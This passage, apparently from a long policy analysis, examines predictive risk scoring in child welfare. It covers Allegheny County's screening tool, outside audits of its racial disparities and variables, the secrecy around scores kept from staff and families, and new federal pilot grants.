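North Carolina may get a model anyway. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reported that in August 2026 ACF chose the state as one of ten jurisdictions to receive about $600,000 each for three-year pilots. Each grant is more than twice what Senate Bill 280 set aside for building a model. Some of the ten will use their grants to sort hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements or paperwork. The bill's pilot clauses do not bind North Carolina's project because they never became law.

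ACF had argued for the technology in March. The summary of its *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) argues that the checklists most agencies use have "minimal predictive accuracy" and that automated models are more accurate and consistent. It also cites evidence that the models could improve safety and reduce disparities. Its key points don't include terms on ownership or disclosure. An internal ACF report did call for transparency about how the tools work and for feedback to check that they work, according to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026).

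The grant terms are more specific. ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) requires agencies to involve families and community groups in design and oversight, monitor their models, share what they learn, and explain how they will recalibrate a model by re-examining the weights of its variables. The last requirement comes closest to public control, because an agency would struggle to re-examine weights that a vendor will not show it. But the notice does not require public ownership of the model, publication of the formula or an outside ethical review, so an agency could still leave recalibration to the vendor.

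Applicants design their own evaluations, which count for up to 10 of the 120 available points. They can earn another 10 by joining, or promising to join, A Home for Every Child, the administration's campaign to raise the ratio of foster homes to children in care.

The terms also call for applicants to show experience with equity and bias mitigation, but to the extent the law permits, they bar spending on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including research. A cautious state might conclude that it cannot use the grant to test a model's accuracy by race, testing that Senate Bill 280 would have required.

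## How much of the Allegheny tool could outsiders see and check?

Allegheny County disclosed more about its model than the federal grants or North Carolina's bill would have required, but access varied. Anyone could see which variables the formula used. Researchers who asked could get case records and the formula's weights, and two groups used them to publish detailed criticism. Hotline staff saw the score but not the reasons for it, and the county did not let families or their lawyers see the score at all.

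### The public

Critics later used admissions in the county's published reports. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and partners, opens with a footnote from the 2017 development report that Putnam-Hornstein co-wrote. In the footnote, the designers called their cutoff for selecting variables "rather arbitrary" and said they had found it by trial and error.

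The published formula did not always match the one in use. The weights the county gave the ACLU in July 2021 differed slightly from those in its report on the second version, because the county had since updated the model. Readers of the reports also could not have known that a technical fault was showing screeners wrong scores. The county confirmed to the Associated Press (AP) that the fault lasted more than two years, according to the AP investigation *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (Pulitzer Center, 2022). *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) dates it from August 2016 to December 2017, about a year and a half.

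Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer who defends parents in family court, told AP that many people do not know the county uses the tool. Vaithianathan said she and her collaborators were open to criticism and committed to showing their work. But when AP asked about the formula's inner workings for a later story, she and Putnam-Hornstein deferred to the county, Ho and Burke (2023) reported in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination*. Deferring to the county is consistent with public ownership, under which the agency answers for its own model, but it left the questions to an agency with an interest in defending the tool.

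### Researchers: the 2023 audit

The ACLU requested data and documents from the county in 2021. It received records of reports from 2010 to 2014 with the names removed, three months of data from early 2021, and the weights for several versions of the tool. It analyzed them with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit. The auditors mostly studied the updated second version because they did not have the case records behind the first or third.

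They examined three design choices: showing staff only the highest score in a household, using juvenile-probation and behavioral-health records, and including variables that never expire.

One child's score can determine how the whole household is treated. Suppose a caller is worried about a five-year-old who scores 5, but the child's 15-year-old sibling scores 18. The sibling's score makes an investigation the default for the whole family. Under this method, the formula would have labeled 33 percent of Black households high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. But when the auditors compared individual scores, they found that Black children and other children received most scores at similar rates.

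The county had a reason to look beyond the five-year-old, because even before the tool existed, its staff had to assess every child in a report. The auditors acknowledged this policy but pointed out that the county could still have shown a separate score for each child.

The auditors tested the choice of records by rebuilding the formula without the juvenile-probation data. Its accuracy on the designers' measure fell only from 73.9 to 73.7 percent, but among families with a probation record, the share labeled high-risk fell by more than 10 percent. The auditors also found people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioral-health record. Scores were up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had one.

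The variables that never expire record whether something has ever happened. Suppose a father spent a night in the county jail at 19 but was never convicted. His household's jail variable changes from 0 to 1, and he can do nothing to change it back. If a neighbor calls the hotline when he is 35, the formula adds the same weight for jail as it would have the year after his arrest. In the audit's data, this variable applied to 65 percent of Black households and 40 percent of other households.

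Removing all such variables also lowered accuracy to 73.7 percent. In reports involving five or more people, removing them reduced the gap between the shares of Black and other households recommended for investigation from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

The auditors concluded that the designers had presented policy choices as technical ones. In a summary for general readers, Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues warned that designers can become "shadow policymakers" unless someone evaluates their decisions and publishes the effects. The accuracy tests support this charge. When two formulas predict almost equally well, designers cannot choose between them on accuracy alone, so someone has to decide whether an old jail record should count against a parent. The charge is weaker for the score that triggers an investigation, because the county set that threshold itself and explained its reasons.

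A racial gap of 15.6 points remained in the tests, which suggests that different choices would not have removed most of the original gap. An average measure of accuracy could hide worse predictions for the few children in most danger. The audit estimated what the tool would have recommended for old reports, so it did not measure what staff decided.

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received no reply by publication. They said the designers did not respond either.

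### Researchers: the Carnegie Mellon studies

Cheng, Stapleton and their colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, asked what would have happened if the tool's score alone had determined the decisions. They assumed that every child with a score of at least 15, the score at which the display changed to "high risk," would be screened in. They compared those hypothetical decisions with the ones staff made using the tool between August 2016 and May 2018.

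In April 2022, after the team had written its paper, county employees objected to its data. They said the variable identifying each child contained errors and that the county used a different one, which the researchers did not have. The county sent a new file on April 27. Two days later the team released its new results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

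| Result | Original data | County's newer data |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: Black children screened in | 71.0% | 67.9% |
| Tool alone: White children screened in | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| Staff with the tool: Black children screened in | 61.8% | 50.2% |
| Staff with the tool: White children screened in | 52.8% | 43.1% |
| Tool alone: accurate decisions | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Staff with the tool: accurate decisions | 46.5% | 50.4% |

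Both sets of data supported the main finding that the tool alone would have produced a racial gap more than twice as large as the one staff produced. But the comparison of accuracy reversed, and the researchers withdrew their claim that the tool was more accurate than the staff. An apparent rise of about 10 points in the screen-in rate after the launch also disappeared. The county's objection was therefore justified for accuracy and the screen-in rate, but not for the racial gap, the result that drew the most attention.

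AP published the findings at the end of that month. It reported that the tool had flagged 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of White children for a "mandatory" investigation, and that staff disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. It also reported that the tool alone would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of all others. AP credited the last two figures to a separate study, but they closely match the Carnegie Mellon results for Black and White children.

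Erin Dalton, by then director of the county's Department of Human Services, did not dispute the team's figures. She called the research a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how the county used the tool, and said the county would never let it decide alone. Her objection is fair as a description of what happened to families, because the staff's decisions were much less unequal than the tool's, but it does not explain why the scores were so unequal. Cheng and colleagues noted that a gap may be justified if one group of children is in greater danger, so the figures alone do not prove the scores wrong.

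The county also gave AP an unpublished analysis in which the developers found "no statistically significant effect" on the racial gap in investigations, but in their 2026 article they report a reduction. The county later posted a rebuttal to AP's story. On an older version of its web page, it also lists a response by Carnegie Mellon researchers to what the county calls inaccuracies in AP's account of their work.

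### Does the criticism count in the county's favor?

Outsiders could make these criticisms because the county cooperated with them. Cheng and colleagues thanked the county for providing data and access to its offices, and hoped other agencies would do the same. In Illinois, where the vendors kept the formula secret, reporters could show that the scores were implausible but could not rebuild the model and test alternatives.

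The county deserves credit for this, and the audit is good evidence that disclosure works as a check on a model's design. But researchers needed the county's help at every stage. The Carnegie Mellon team had thousands of records and still got some results wrong because nobody had told it which variables were reliable. The ACLU received the weights but got no response to its findings. The county also didn't have to change anything as a result of disclosure. The auditors believed that several of the choices they criticized still shaped the third version, which was in use when they published.

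### Hotline staff

The people who used the score every day knew little about it. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors at the county hotline in 2021. Most had used the tool for years but did not know which data it relied on, and one screener asked the interviewer how it worked. Their training had covered how to run the tool and read the result.

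The county deliberately kept this information from staff. The designers and administrators feared that screeners who understood the formula would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. The researchers agreed that this can happen in child-welfare work. But the county had published the formula on the web, and screeners could influence few of the inputs, since most came from government records. The secrecy therefore offered limited protection against manipulation, and it made mistakes harder for staff to spot.

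Staff tried to work out the tool's formula. They guessed a family's score before running the tool, and discussed results that made no sense to them, such as a 19 for a family whose current allegations seemed minor. In one case, a screener believed a score was high mainly because the records included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff overrode the score. In another, the screener decided a parent's old criminal record no longer mattered because the parent had been out of trouble for a decade. A list of general weights would not have shown them how much each fact contributed to a particular score. One screener wanted to be able to remove a fact and see how the score changed.

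Bruce Noel, who oversaw the screeners, told AP that his team did not have much input into developing the tool. Nico'Lee Biddle, a former contractor for the agency who worked outside the hotline, said that she and her colleagues could read the report and the screening decision but never saw the tool.

Research on child-welfare workers at other stages of the decision process suggests that unexplained scores are easy to dismiss. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analyzed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied on old records and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decisions to match the score.

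### Families

Parents could read about the formula online, but Ho and Burke reported in January 2023 that the county did not allow families or their lawyers to know the family's score. The county also withholds the score from investigating caseworkers to avoid biasing them, but that reason does not apply to parents.

Dalton told AP she feared that parents who knew their scores might avoid services they needed, presumably because using those services could leave a record. Noel was torn, and worried that the tool was too complex to explain. Frank argued that families should have all the information in their file. She recalled that a judge once demanded a family's score and the county resisted because it did not want the score to influence the case. She also said that around 2018 she heard a social worker mention a mother's score in court. County officials said they could not imagine how that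 could happen.

Dalton's concern is reasonable, but secrecy does not remove the incentive to avoid services. Some of Frank's clients already wondered whether the county was watching them because they had used public assistance, and she could not tell them. Secrecy also prevents parents from correcting mistakes. If the father in jail had been listed in error and the screener had not noticed, the family could not have found out that he had raised their score.

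Other agencies have made different choices about sharing scores. In 2022, Douglas County, Colorado, said it would give scores to families who asked. Larimer County, which was testing its own tool, also planned to share scores, and Thad Paul, a manager there, called withholding them "unethical." Oregon kept its scores private.

It is unclear whether Allegheny's rule still applies. The older version of the county's web page said that the score "is not shared beyond call screening." The current version says the tool is still in use, but not who may see a score or how a family could challenge one.

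### The Justice Department's inquiry

Frank took her concerns to the Justice Department in October 2022, filing a complaint for a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. Ho and Burke reported that several other people had filed civil-rights complaints that fall. Two sources said that lawyers in the department's Civil Rights Division had urged them to file, citing AP's reporting.

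The complaints concerned the tool's treatment of disability. AP had found that the formula at times used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, and data on Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit that covers people with disabilities. Traci LaLiberte, an expert on child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, objected that such data measure what people cannot change instead of how they behave. The county answered that the data helped predict removals and that parents with disabilities may need more support. It also said it had removed some disability-related data in past updates.

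The legal status of the inquiry was never clear. The department declined to comment, the county said it had not heard from the department, and Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan said they were unaware of any scrutiny. The Associated Press later wrote that its reporting had launched a civil-rights investigation, but did not say how the investigation ended. *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, a note by HRDAG, the ACLU's partner in the audit, gives no outcome either. It also says the department's concern prompted the ACLU's work, but that is unlikely because the ACLU had its data more than a year before the complaints.

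### Objections that openness cannot answer

Some critics would oppose the tool even if the county showed every family its score. Virginia Eubanks, whose 2018 account of the tool the county disputed, argued that the tool's data cover mainly people who use public services. WITF (2021), a Pennsylvania public broadcaster, quotes her Wired article, where she pointed out that the county has no records of parents who pay for private drug treatment or counseling. If two parents have the same addiction and only one goes to a public clinic, only that parent's treatment can affect a score. Publishing the formula lets people see this problem but does not add the missing records.

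Noel accepted much of this point. He told AP that the families his office deals with will score higher than White middle-class families, who have less involvement with public systems. In 2022 Dalton was considering adding private insurance data, which would make the records more even but require searching more people's medical histories.

More broadly, the county and its ethical reviewers defend the tool by arguing that critics should compare it with the alternatives. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* notes that the county had no structured risk assessment before the tool. This is a good answer to critics who want to return to the old hotline, but some want a different kind of alternative.

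Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, held seven workshops with 35 people, mostly parents whom agencies had investigated and people who worked in child welfare. Of the 32 who answered a survey question about current risk models, 19 disagreed that the models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Most participants lived in New York or California, and many of the parents were recruited through one advocacy organization, so the results do not represent families in Allegheny. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites earlier research in which families and workers saw considerable benefit in some uses of such tools.

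The workshop participants suggested giving money directly to families, improving caseworkers' training and working conditions, and building a tool to advise teachers and other professionals when not to call a hotline. Some wanted to abolish the child-welfare system. Others would keep the data but use them to judge the agencies. One participant, who had worked in the system for 31 years, said that six earlier cases on a family's record mean the system failed to help six times.
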